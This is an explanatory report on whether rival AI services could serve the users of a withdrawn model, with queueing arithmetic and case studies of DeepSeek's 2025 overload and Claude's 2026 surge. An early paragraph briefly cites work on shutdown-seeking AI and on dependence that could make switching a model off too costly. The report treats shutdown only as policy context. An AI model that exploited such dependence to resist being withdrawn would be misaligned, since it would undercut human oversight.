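# Whether Other AI Services Could Absorb the Demand of a Withdrawn Model

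## Spare serving capacity and what a withdrawal does to it

AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude run in data centres on accelerators, chips built for machine learning. Most are graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia, but Google makes its own, called TPUs. The industry calls running a trained model "inference", as distinct from training, and sells it by the token, a small unit of text that models process and produce. Each answer occupies part of an accelerator for anywhere from under a second for a short reply to several minutes for a long programming task.

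A widely used model sometimes becomes unavailable because its developer retires it, a fault takes it down, or a government orders it off the market. Its users then look for another model, and the requests they bring are called displaced demand. Other services can answer those requests only with chips that are free at that hour.

People disagree about how much harm withdrawing a model would do. One view is that an economy could come to depend on a model so heavily that switching it off would do too much damage, even when there was good reason to. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), which proposes AI systems whose top objective is to shut themselves down, acknowledges that people might come to depend on such a system before it succeeds in shutting down. It says they could "perhaps" go back to slightly less capable models, provided the damage is not too immediate. *How Could AI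 Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that organisations that share a model may also share its vulnerabilities. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on orders to halt AI systems, proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the people they serve a duty to keep essential services running through an interruption. It finds no such requirement in the AI rules now in force; the EU's AI Act says only that redundancy "may" be one way to make a system robust.

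The opposing view is that users would simply move to another model. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, an essay on the economics of AI companies, supply much of the case for it, although their subject is profit rather than emergencies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models that perform similarly. For a growing share of uses an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is good enough. Routing tools that work with any provider remove most of the labour of switching. (They expect this to change as the companies sell products that accumulate a customer's own knowledge and are harder to leave.)

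A customer can send a request to a different provider within minutes, but that provider needs spare chips to answer it. Narayanan and Kapur concede that there is "arguably a token capacity constraint today" and expect it to pass. That is a fair simplification in a forecast of long-run margins, but when a model is withdrawn, other providers can absorb its demand only with the chips available at the time.

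### How a request uses an accelerator

An accelerator processes a request in two phases, which *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (Ramani and Tantawi, 2026) describes in order to predict waiting times. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt in parallel. Longer prompts take more work, and the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it can do that work. In decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time. Each token takes little arithmetic, but the chip has to read back the stored results for every earlier token in the conversation, so its memory speed limits how fast it can produce the answer.

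An open conversation uses memory to hold those stored results, called the key-value cache. *Vesta* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of request scheduling at the Chinese company Tencent, reports that the cache for a single request of 64,000 tokens takes up 10 gigabytes on Tencent's model Hy3. Each GPU in the study's test cluster has 96 gigabytes of memory, and the model's parameters take up part of that.

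A chip that served one conversation at a time would spend most of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory. Servers therefore process requests in batches, fetching the parameters once per pass and using them to advance many conversations by a step. Each request added to a batch slightly slows the responses to all the others. Ramani and Tantawi model the time for a pass as α + Xδ, where α is a fixed overhead, X is the number of requests in the batch, and δ is the time each request adds.

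*INFERENCE-FLEET-SIM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a simulator for deciding how many GPUs to buy, uses the same kind of formula. For Llama-3-70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, on Nvidia's H100, it sets the overhead at 4 milliseconds per pass and adds 0.32 milliseconds for each conversation in the batch. With 50 conversations, a pass takes 20 milliseconds, so each user gets 50 tokens a second and the chip produces 2,500. If the operator promises each user 100 tokens a second, only 18 conversations fit, and the chip's total output drops by about a quarter, to about 1,840 tokens a second.

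Conversation length affects capacity at least as much. In the same simulator, an A100, the generation before the H100, has memory for 128 conversations of about 8,000 tokens or 16 of about 65,000. A provider's capacity in requests per second is therefore defined only for a given mix of lengths and a given promise on speed. The promise is usually that 99 requests in 100 will receive their first token within a set time.

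After a withdrawal, load on the remaining services rises faster than the number of requests, for at least the first turns, because the displaced conversations arrive without a cache. Zou and colleagues studied production traffic from AI agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task, and found that 80.6% of requests could reuse at least 90% of their prompt from the cache. Those requests skip nearly all of the prefill. A conversation that arrives from another company's model needs the full prefill on its first request, and the prompts in one peak-hour sample averaged 83,000 tokens. The traces show a milder form of this effect on ordinary mornings. Between 06:30 and 08:00, as new sessions came in, the share of reusable work fell while the number of requests rose.

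### Headroom

Let C be a service's full capacity, the work its chips would do if all of them were busy all the time. Let u be the highest utilisation, or busy share, at which the service still meets its speed target, and L its current load. The product uC is the serving capacity, and what remains after the load is the headroom:

S = uC − L

A service with C = 100, u = 0.9 and L = 80 has headroom of 90 − 80 = 10. Although a fifth of its fleet is idle, it can accept only 10 more units of work, an eighth of its current load. If 15 units of displaced demand arrive, the chips can do the work, since 95 is less than 100, but answers come later than promised. If 25 units arrive, work comes in faster than the chips can finish it, and the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts.

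Headroom also varies by hour. Operators size their fleets for peak load, and Zou and colleagues describe a load that follows the working day, with much of the capacity idle at quiet times and most machines near saturation at busy ones. If the load on the example service falls to 35 at night, S is 55. A withdrawal that overloads the service at 11 a.m. might have little effect at 3 a.m.

### Why u is below 1

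Requests arrive at random, sometimes in bursts, and a server that is nearly always busy has little idle time to clear the backlog. In the simplest model of a queue, with one server and random arrivals, the mean wait at utilisation u is u/(1−u) service times. If a request takes ten seconds of work on average, raising utilisation from 80% to 95% increases the mean wait from 40 seconds (4 service times) to 190 seconds (19 service times).

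Large services do far better than this, because a request can go to whichever server is free. Zou and colleagues use Erlang-C, the standard formula for such a pool. It predicts that the mean wait for a pool of four servers at 45% utilisation is 7.1% as long as with four separate queues. The table gives the formula's mean waits, measured in service times, for busier servers and a larger pool.

| Utilisation | One server | Pool of 4 | Pool of 100 |
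|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.75 | 0.001 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 19 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 99 | 24 | 0.9 |

A pool of 100 servers can run at 95% with hardly any queue. This tends to leave less room for displaced demand, because idle chips cost money and an operator who can run close to full has good reason to. Under the rule of square-root staffing, which *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) traces to work by Halfin and Whitt in 1981, spare capacity needs to grow only with the square root of the load. If 100 servers' worth of work requires 10 spare servers, 10,000 servers' worth requires 100, so the margin shrinks from 10% to 1%. A margin of that size covers random fluctuation but would not cover a rival's customers.

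In practice, operators keep more spare capacity than the rule requires. Chen and colleagues cap utilisation at 85% in their planning calculations and allow separately for broken machines. One reason to keep more is that requests vary so much in length. *Queue & AI* (2026) corrects for this on a single server by multiplying the wait by (1 + c²)/2, where c² is the variance of the service time divided by the square of its mean. In the simplest queue, c² is 1 and the wait is unchanged. At c² = 9 the factor is 5, so requests to a server that is 80% busy wait 20 service times instead of 4. Requests also arrive in bursts. Ramani and Tantawi cite a 213-day record of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI services in which traffic was burstier than their model assumes. They warn that the model therefore underestimates waits, and by more as the system nears saturation.

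In an extreme case, Chen and colleagues simulated 24 H100s receiving 20 requests a second from coding agents, with a target of 1,000 milliseconds to the first token for 99% of requests. The fleet missed the target, at 1,052 milliseconds, even though it was only about 30% utilised, because some requests held their place in memory for five minutes and others had to wait behind them. With one more GPU and a separate pool for long requests, the figure fell to 17 milliseconds for short requests and 147 for long ones.

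This result needs some caution because the workload is synthetic, the first fleet missed the target by only 5%, and in another run of the same simulator 25 GPUs met the target at 292 milliseconds with requests assigned to them at random. But the first fleet missed the target even though its u, as defined above, was below 0.3, which is a good reason to distrust estimates of spare capacity based on utilisation.

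A fleet can also have spare capacity and still run short, because many large services run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. *CROSSFLOW* (Xu, Ardestani and colleagues, 2026), a study by engineers at Meta, tracked the ratio of uncached input tokens to output tokens in a large fleet, minute by minute. In one use case the peak was 4.7 times the mean. The ratio measures the mix of the two kinds of work, so total traffic could have stayed flat throughout. Across four use cases, sizing each group of chips for the 95th percentile of its own demand left between 11% and 18% of capacity idle in one phase while the other might be short. Users arriving from a withdrawn model with long, uncached prompts would crowd the prefill chips and leave decode chips with room to spare.

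### What happens to the chips

In a model withdrawal, the operator switches off one model and keeps running the rest. The accelerators that served it are then free to load something else. In an operator loss, a provider stops serving all its models, and its chips fall idle. The loss of a data centre takes away some of an operator's chips but none of its models. *HACO* (Li and Du, 2026) mentions one such incident, a "thermal event" in Microsoft's West Europe cloud region.

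Suppose that 50 of the example service's 80 units of load come from one model, which is then withdrawn, and that its users accept another of the operator's models. If the substitute needs the same computation per request, C and L don't change and the headroom is still 10. If it needs one and a half times the computation, the load becomes 30 + 75 = 105, which exceeds the fleet's capacity of 90. The load just reaches capacity if the substitute needs 1.2 times the computation, since 30 + 60 = 90. A smaller, older model that needs half the computation reduces the load to 55 and increases the headroom to 35, though its answers are somewhat worse.

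This assumes that the users stay. If they leave for rivals, the operator has 60 units of spare capacity it doesn't need, while the rivals have to serve the extra demand. To put that capacity to use, the operator has to rent out the hardware or win the customers back.

An operator loss is worse because all 80 units of demand need another service, and the other services gain no chips to serve them. A data centre failure that takes out a quarter of the fleet leaves a serving capacity of 67.5 units against a load of 80. The operator is then 12.5 units short for its own customers, and some of that unmet demand moves to other services as spillover, the extra load that one service's failure puts on another.

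Freed hardware also takes time to become useful. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a small cluster took 11 minutes from launch to start serving GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 17 and a half minutes to start serving GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. Loading the parameters onto a worker took 19 seconds for the first model and about two minutes for the second; most of the rest went on initialisation and warm-up. The engineers started the machines one after another and did not try to minimise the time, so a practised operator might well be quicker. Demand, however, can move in a single minute. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) used a script to record that access ended at 6:59 p.m. Pacific time.

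### Who gets refused

Once the load passes uC, an operator can make everyone wait or refuse some requests. Services often refuse requests, through two mechanisms that look alike to customers. A rate limit caps the requests or tokens one customer may use in a period. The service refuses anything above the cap, even if it has idle chips, and by web convention returns status code 429, "too many requests". A service that has run out of capacity also refuses customers who are well within their limits, typically with code 503, "service unavailable", though Anthropic uses 529 for overload. These codes are imperfect evidence of a shortage, because some providers also send 429 when their shared pool is full, and customers' software often retries refused requests immediately.

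Rate limits restrict new customers most, because providers commonly start an account on a low limit and raise it as the customer builds a payment record. A company that moves its whole workload to a new provider in one afternoon can therefore hit its limit even if the provider has plenty of chips.

Contracts divide the headroom further. Some customers pay for reserved capacity, which is chips or throughput that the operator holds for them whether they use it or not. The rest share an on-demand pool, with no guarantee. If customers of the example service have reserved 40 of its 100 units and are using 28, while on-demand users are using 52 of the other 60, total headroom is 10, as before. With u at 0.9 in both parts, the reserved part has 36 − 28 = 8 to spare and the shared pool has 54 − 52 = 2. A newcomer without a contract can count on only the 2 units in the shared pool. The operator may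 lend out the other 8 in quiet times, but it has to return them when the customers who reserved them ask, and a customer who reserved them as a backup will want them at the same time as everybody else.

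## DeepSeek's overload in January and February 2025

In early 2025 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, attracted more users than it could serve. It limited registrations, then stopped accepting new payments from software developers, and its service was unreliable for about a month. Soon afterwards DeepSeek published detailed figures on its chips, so outsiders can roughly estimate how much load those chips were carrying. Its models were also open-weight, so other companies could have run them to serve the excess demand.

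### From release to reopening

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and its phone app in January 2025, on the 8th for Android and the 10th for iPhones. On 20 January it released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. The app reached the top of Apple's free app rankings over the weekend of 25 and 26 January, according to AIN's *DeepSeek experiences cyber attack and limits new user registration as popularity soars* (2025). On Monday 27 January, Claburn reported in The Register that it ranked just above ChatGPT in the US store.

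Silicon UK's *DeepSeek Ends Promotional API Pricing Amidst Demand Surge* reports user numbers from the time. Aicpb.com, which tracks AI products, counted 21 million active users within three weeks of the DeepSeek app's launch. ChatGPT had 1.46 million daily users 20 days after its release in 2022. Appfigures, which tracks app stores, ranked DeepSeek first in downloads in more than 140 markets. 至顶智库 (2025), a Chinese research group, reports that an index of interest in DeepSeek on the Chinese messaging app WeChat rose from about 60 million on 28 December to 980 million on 31 January. The index measures attention rather than use, but a sixteenfold rise in five weeks is far more than an operator would plan for.

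The service began to fail that weekend. IsDown's *Outage in DeepSeek* (2025) records a 41-minute outage late on 26 January, Beijing time, and IsDown lists another of about two hours the next afternoon. At 21:33 that evening, DeepSeek (2025) opened an entry in its public fault log for degraded performance on both the chat page and the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models. DeepSeek closed the entry on 8 February, opened a second one three minutes later, and closed that on 26 February. The log therefore shows almost thirty days of nearly continuous trouble.

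The service was down for only part of that time. Baptista (2026) found in *China's DeepSeek AI chatbot suffers longest outage since viral rise* that the API had day-long outages in late January, while the chat page had no major outage longer than two hours. Users of the chat page and app often got a message that the servers were busy.

Shortly after midnight on 28 January, DeepSeek announced that it was limiting registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks". Existing users could still log in. For a time it accepted only Chinese phone numbers for registration, though Claburn found that sign-ups through Google accounts apparently worked about two hours after the notice. DeepSeek later reopened sign-ups, as Jitterbit's *DeepSeek reopens new user sign-ups despite ongoing security concerns* reports.

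On 6 February, Reuters' *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups* reported that DeepSeek had stopped letting developers add credit to their prepaid accounts, though they could still spend what they had. Unlike a rate limit, this let existing customers continue at full speed until their credit ran out, but it shut out developers who had not yet paid. It protected customers with remaining credit from further growth in developers' traffic.

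Two days later the price of V3 rose from $0.14 to $0.27 per million input tokens and from $0.27 to $1.10 per million output tokens. Silicon UK attributes the increase to the surge in demand. But *DeepSeek Halts API Service as Chinese Developer of Hit Chatbot Runs Out* (Ning, 2025), written the day before the increase, describes the old price as a discount with a fixed end date. The increase is therefore poor evidence of a shortage, although a fourfold rise in the output price must have discouraged some use.

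DeepSeek started accepting top-ups again around 25 February, 19 days after the suspension. PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Resumes Allowing AI Access Following Capacity Shortages*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says that servers would still be strained during the day.

### Demand, attacks and the supply of chips

DeepSeek blamed its service problems on attackers in January and on a lack of servers in February. There is decent evidence for both causes, but it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

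DeepSeek was certainly attacked. NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025) gives start times for waves of denial-of-service attacks, which try to overwhelm a service with traffic. Most of the attacks NSFOCUS saw were reflection attacks. In these, the attacker sends small requests to public machines, such as time servers, with the victim's address forged as the return address, so the machines send much larger replies to the victim. The replies clog the victim's network connection but put no load on its accelerators. XLab, another Chinese security firm, saw attacks from early January, before R1 was released. According to Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025), XLab said that on 27 and 28 January the attackers switched to requests that imitate ordinary visitors and are much harder to filter out. Two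 networks of hijacked devices had joined in by 30 January, according to Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025).

However, the attack times don't match the early outages well. On 26 January, NSFOCUS saw a wave begin at 13:12, but the outage began at about 23:00. On 27 January, the first outage had ended by 16:45, the wave began at 18:09, and the long incident opened at 21:33. The waves lasted 35 minutes on average, so neither wave overlapped an outage. NSFOCUS may have missed other kinds of attack, and damage can outlast the traffic that caused it. NSFOCUS also sells protection against such attacks, as TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* points out, and DeepSeek never told TechTarget what kind of attack it had suffered.

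Some of the traffic that XLab counted as hostile may have come from people trying to use DeepSeek. Traffic that imitates ordinary visitors looks much like traffic from real ones, and DeepSeek had just gained several million of them. XLab also saw a burst of attempts to guess passwords, all from US addresses. Half of the addresses belonged to VPNs, which hide a user's location, and XLab thought this might be connected with DeepSeek's restrictions on foreign phone numbers.

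The evidence that ordinary demand caused the overload is much stronger for February than for January. The long log entry last mentions attacks on 28 January. On 1 February DeepSeek logged a fix and moved to monitoring. Five days later it suspended top-ups, and Engadget's *DeepSeek limits model access due to overwhelming server demand* quotes its notice as citing "current server resource constraints". The second log entry, as IsDown copied it, contains only a promise to "optimize the system". Strain that returns every day during working hours also looks like customer demand, since attackers have no reason to keep to those hours. XLab put the peak of the 28 January attacks between three and four in the morning, Beijing time.

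A shortage of servers could reflect slow purchasing or export controls. Fortune (2026) describes US rules that bar Chinese developers from buying Nvidia's most advanced processors. DeepSeek served its models on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under earlier rules. By 2025 Nvidia could no longer sell the H800 there, so DeepSeek could not order more. Export controls therefore made a quick expansion harder, but DeepSeek might still have rented H800s from a Chinese cloud company or used chips from Huawei.

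### The size of the fleet

DeepSeek published parts of its serving software over a week, then ended the week with an account of the whole system, DeepSeek's *Day 6*. It covers all traffic to V3 and R1 from the website, the app and the API in the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, two days after top-ups resumed. A node is a server with eight H800 GPUs.

| Measure | Published figure | What follows from it |
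|---|---|---|
| Nodes in use at peak | 278 | 2,224 GPUs |
| Nodes in use on average | 226.75 | 1,814 GPUs, 82% of the peak |
| Input tokens in the day | 608 billion | 7.04 million a second |
| Output tokens in the day | 168 billion | 1.94 million a second |
| Input throughput per node | about 73,700 tokens a second | 95.5 nodes on prefill |
| Output throughput per node | about 14,800 tokens a second | 131.4 nodes on decode |

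The last two rows of the table add up to 226.9 nodes, almost exactly the published average. This suggests that the throughput figures are averages over all the hours the nodes were in use, including quiet ones, rather than the most a node could do. Multiplying them by 278 would therefore not give DeepSeek's capacity.

DeepSeek's fleet was very small for such a widely discussed app. If the 21 million users counted in January were still active a month later, there were about 9,400 users for each GPU in use at peak. Users received 20 to 22 tokens a second, so a total output of 1.94 million tokens a second means about 93,000 answers were in progress at an average moment, or one for every 230 users. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the fleet cost $87,072 a day. *DeepSeek Open Infra* (Srivathsun, 2025), a set of lecture slides, reports that V3 was trained on 2,048 H800s, close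 to the number serving the public at the busiest hour. The slides also give a rough figure of 16,000 H100s, which are better chips, for training Meta's Llama 3.1.

DeepSeek had a strong commercial reason to add capacity. If it had billed every token at R1's price, it would have taken in $562,027 that day, more than six times the rental cost. Its actual revenue was much lower because the app and website were free, V3 was cheaper and night-time use was discounted. Still, a company with margins of that order on its paid traffic would not choose to turn customers away for 19 days, which indirectly supports the view that DeepSeek couldn't get the chips.

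Its daily routine points the same way. DeepSeek wrote that it runs inference on all its nodes at peak daytime hours and moves some to research and training at night, when load is low. The gap between the peak of 278 and the average of 226.75 comes to 1,230 node-hours a day. If the transfer took place entirely within eight hours of the night, it would have released 154 nodes on average over those hours, more than half the fleet. In the terms of the previous section, headroom was large at 3 a.m. and close to zero in the afternoon. By day DeepSeek had already taken the chips back from its researchers, and in this cluster at least it had nowhere else to turn. (It may have had other machines that the account leaves out.)

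The speed of 20 to 22 tokens a second is probably another sign of strained capacity, since it suggests that DeepSeek was processing requests in very large batches. The slowness affected R1's users more than most because they also had to wait for the model's reasoning. At that speed, a response with 2,000 tokens of reasoning and text takes about a minute and a half.

### Other companies that hosted the model

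According to vLLM's *DeepSeek-R1*, R1 has the same architecture as V3, so a host that had set up V3 in December or January needed little new engineering. Major cloud services in both China and the United States had deployed DeepSeek's models by the second week of February, according to Silicon UK. This was less than four weeks after R1's release and within days of the suspension of top-ups. Developers who could not buy credit from DeepSeek could therefore get the same model elsewhere, which is not possible when a company withdraws a closed model.

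The hosts could not run R1 as cheaply as DeepSeek did, because the model needs very large batches to run efficiently. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model contains 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only eight of them. A batch of 64 conversations sends an average of two tokens to each expert, yet the server still has to read most of the experts from memory on every pass. DeepSeek got much larger batches by spreading one copy of the model over 18 nodes (144 GPUs) for decode and four nodes for prefill. On its published averages, each decode group would have been processing more than 12,000 conversations at once, with around 400 tokens for each expert.

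A host that has just put R1 on one or two servers has neither the machines for this nor the customers to fill the batches. vLLM, a widely used serving program, now runs R1 by default on a single server with eight H200s, so a small host could offer the model, but at a higher cost per token. Serving R1 cheaply depended on already having many customers, which is a problem for a company meant to take the overflow.

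It also depended on software. DeepSeek did not release its code for communication between GPUs, among other components, until the last week of February. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), published on 5 May, describes what its developers believed to be the first open-source system to come near DeepSeek's throughput at large scale. On 12 nodes of eight H100s, it processed 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens per second per node. The output figure is higher than DeepSeek's own, but it comes from a test with 2,000-token prompts, whereas DeepSeek's is an average over real traffic with a typical context of about 5,000 tokens. LMSYS put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged for its chat model. So hosts using public software could match DeepSeek's efficiency about three and a half months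 after R1 came out, which was two months after the rush ended.

The delay seems to be typical. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracks how well various chips ran DeepSeek's V4 from its release in April 2026, and reports that performance improved a hundredfold in 26 days.

Outside hosts probably took a useful share of the developers' overflow traffic but not much of the rest. Hardware was not the obstacle. If an outside host got a third of DeepSeek's output from each GPU, serving DeepSeek's entire late-February load would have required about 5,400 GPUs on average, a third of what Meta had used to train one model. But most of the people whom DeepSeek's servers refused were using a free app, and cloud companies sold R1 to programmers by the token. The app's users needed another app with R1 inside it. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical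 Model* (2025) mentions that Perplexity, an AI search company, ran its own multi-node deployment. DeepSeek was still strained during the day at the end of February, weeks after the clouds had the model, which also suggests that many users stayed with DeepSeek.

Hosting eventually grew. According to Aleph Alpha, DeepSeek's V3 was the most used open-weight model in late July 2025 on OpenRouter, which passes requests to many hosts.

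### New demand and displaced demand

The rush to DeepSeek is an imperfect guide to what would happen if a model were withdrawn. People who saw the "server busy" message in January 2025 had only just started using the service. They could go back to ChatGPT or whatever they had used the week before, and many could try DeepSeek again at night. A company whose software depends on a withdrawn model would still have work to run and could not return to its old service.

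Displaced traffic might also take more computation per request than DeepSeek's own traffic did. DeepSeek's users had short conversations, with an average of about 5,000 tokens of context stored as each output token was generated, while prompts in Zou and colleagues' sample of agent traffic averaged 83,000 tokens. And 56.3% of DeepSeek's input tokens came from its cache, leaving 266 billion for the chips to process. If the same conversations had arrived from another company's model with nothing cached, the chips would have had to process 2.3 times as many input tokens, at least at first.

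In other respects DeepSeek was an unusually bad case. It was a small company under export controls, while the largest American providers have far more chips and can order new ones. A withdrawal can also free hardware, whereas a surge in one app's popularity does not. The case is closest to an operator loss, in which users move to a service that gains no chips to serve them. The delays are worrying for that situation. Service was degraded for a month, and DeepSeek took no new money from developers for 19 days, even though others were free to run the model.

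### Reliability since 2025

DeepSeek has since grown far larger, with more than 355 million users by February 2026 (South China Morning Post, cited in TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Outage Shakes AI Service Used by 355M Worldwide*). Its later record includes nothing like the month-long trouble of 2025. Pingoru's *DeepSeek Outage History* (2026) lists 23 incidents between November 2025 and early May 2026. Half of them lasted 33 minutes or less, and only two lasted more than two hours. The worst took down the chatbot overnight on 29–30 March, and DeepSeek gave no reason for it. Pingoru puts its length at 10 hours 13 minutes and Baptista at 7 hours 13 minutes, possibly because the incident did not count as a major outage the whole time.

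DeepSeek was still short of chips when it launched V4. It priced the Pro version at up to 12 times the smaller Flash version, citing "constraints in high-end compute capacity", as Digital Pakistan reports from Reuters. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In* reports that the company expected limits on throughput until Huawei shipped its new Ascend systems in quantity in the second half of 2026. In August, DeepSeek raised the price of V4-Pro output from 6 yuan per million tokens to 27 yuan at peak hours (9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing) and 13.5 yuan at other times, according to Caixin Global's *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%* (2026).

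Those hours make up 29% of the day, and 15 of the 23 incidents in Pingoru's list began within them. The reason may be heavy load, or that engineers make changes during working hours and some of those changes cause failures. TechNode's *DeepSeek implements fix after partial outage affects chat and API services* (2026) reports that a partial outage of the chat service and API began at 8:11 a.m. on 15 October 2026 and that DeepSeek announced a fix at 12:49 p.m. The outage therefore lasted through the whole morning peak. The outage of 1 December began at 3:17 p.m. and lasted 14 minutes according to IsAIDownNow's *DeepSeek outage on 1 December 2026* (2026).

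## The move from ChatGPT to Claude in March 2026

The surge of users to DeepSeek in 2025 came mostly from curiosity about a new service. In March 2026, Claude took in a surge of users who were leaving ChatGPT. ChatGPT still worked, so they could go back to it at any time.

Users switched for political reasons. On Friday 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost its contract with the Pentagon because it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later, after the department agreed to similar limits. Many ChatGPT users were angry anyway, and a campaign called QuitGPT urged them to cancel.

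### How many people moved

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports, using data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, that Claude rose from 124th in Apple's US app store on 28 January to first on 28 February. Its US downloads doubled in two days, rising by 37% on Friday 27 February and by another 51% on Saturday. On Monday 2 March, Claude had 149,000 US downloads and ChatGPT had 124,000, according to Appfigures data cited in daily.dev's *Claude’s consumer growth surge continues after Pentagon deal debacle*. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was only fifth on Google's app store that day, and that its daily sign-ups had quadrupled since the start of the year. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude is adding over a million new users every day* reports that Mike Krieger, an Anthropic executive, soon afterwards put daily sign-ups at more than a million.

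The app's daily users also increased quickly, from 5 million at the beginning of February to 11.3 million on 2 March, according to estimates from Similarweb, another analytics firm, cited in Briefly's *Claude's consumer growth surge continues after Pentagon deal debacle*.

The share of ChatGPT's users who left is harder to estimate. The most quoted figure is a 295% rise in US uninstalls in a day, but Sensor Tower did not publish the daily count behind it. ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday. Some of that was probably the usual weekend dip, since Lee puts them only 2% below the previous week, and worldwide they rose 3% on the Monday. Alberto, in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, compared the 2.5 million signatures that QuitGPT claimed with ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, a share of just under 0.3%. However, some people who signed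 will have stayed, and others will have left without signing.

Claude's app gained 6.3 million daily users between early February and 2 March, while ChatGPT had 250.5 million on mobile, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash*. If all of Claude's new users had abandoned ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost roughly 2.5% of its daily mobile users. Many evidently used both. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* reports that, in a panel of US consumers, 72.5% of those paying for both services in December 2025 still had ChatGPT six months later, compared with 80.4% of those who had paid for ChatGPT alone. ChatGPT's growth soon offset any loss, and by late September it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to TechnologyChecker's *ChatGPT Statistics Q3 2026*.

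### The outage of 2 March

Claude's chat site had already had errors for 2.9 hours on 28 February, the day the app reached first place, as IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2026) records. The larger failure came on the Monday. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, console, and claude code* (2026) gives the sequence, in UTC:

| Time | Anthropic's notice |
|---|---|
| 11:49 | Investigating errors |
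| 12:21 | API "working as intended"; trouble in claude.ai and in logging in and out |
| 13:22 | Cause identified |
| 13:37 | Some API methods also failing |
| 15:25 | Fix in place |
| 15:47 | Resolved |

By this record, the incident lasted just under four hours. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* reports that problems began at about 5 a.m. in New York, nearly two hours before the first notice. Users may therefore have noticed them well before Anthropic did.

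Anthropic then began investigating errors on Claude Opus 4.6, one of its main models, at 16:50, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude hit by widespread service outage (updated)* (2026). IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) shows that the errors lasted 1.1 hours and affected the API as well as the chat site. Another incident, which IsDown classes as minor in *Elevated errors in claude.ai, cowork, platform, claude code* (2026), lasted about seven hours.

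Tom's Guide reported that the API and business integrations were "mostly unaffected", and concluded that the back-end systems had stayed stable while the consumer products were under strain. This account fits the first hour and three quarters, but it fits the rest of the morning less well because some API methods were failing by then, and it doesn't fit the Opus errors at all.

The failed logins help locate the morning's bottleneck. When a person uses the chat app, ordinary servers and databases handle the login and load the account and past conversations. A program using the API skips the login page and sends a secret key with each request. Both kinds of request end up at the accelerators. If those had been full, API customers should have had slow answers or refusals from the start, unless Anthropic kept separate chips for them. It may have done so, but a shortage of chips would not stop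 anyone logging in, so the morning's trouble very probably began in the login system or the web servers. Overloaded accelerators better explain the afternoon, when one model failed on every route to it, though a bad software update to that model would have looked the same.

Anthropic attributed the outage to "unprecedented demand", according to Tom's Guide. Volume alone is a slightly odd explanation for failed logins. A million sign-ups a day is about 12 a second, and a large web service should handle several times that, even with existing users also logging in and retrying. The surge more likely exposed a weakness in the login system that engineers could fix without adding GPUs.

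The same two kinds of failure recurred through March. On March 11, logins to Claude.ai and to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, failed for 2.8 hours while the API kept working, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai (including login issues for Claude Code)* (2026). On March 18, chat and Claude Code logins failed for about 50 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai* (2026). On March 26, errors on the Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 models affected the API too. That incident lasted 2 hours 53 minutes, according to Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026).

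### Rationing in the spring

In March, Anthropic first tried to shift demand away from peak hours by doubling usage allowances for anyone using Claude outside 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, when it is morning on the US east coast and afternoon in Europe. Days later, on 26 March, it reduced how much subscribers and free users could do in one session at peak hours, but left weekly limits unchanged. An Anthropic engineer, Thariq Shihipar, estimated that about 7% of users would hit a session limit they would not have hit before, and advised them to run heavy background jobs off-peak, according to The Letter Two's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem* (2026).

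A peak-hour limit reduces load when spare capacity is lowest and lets customers do the same work later. This works better for batch jobs than for people with a noon deadline.

In April, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that demand had stretched its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours". Customers had been complaining of worse performance, and many suspected that the company was secretly using less computation to save resources.

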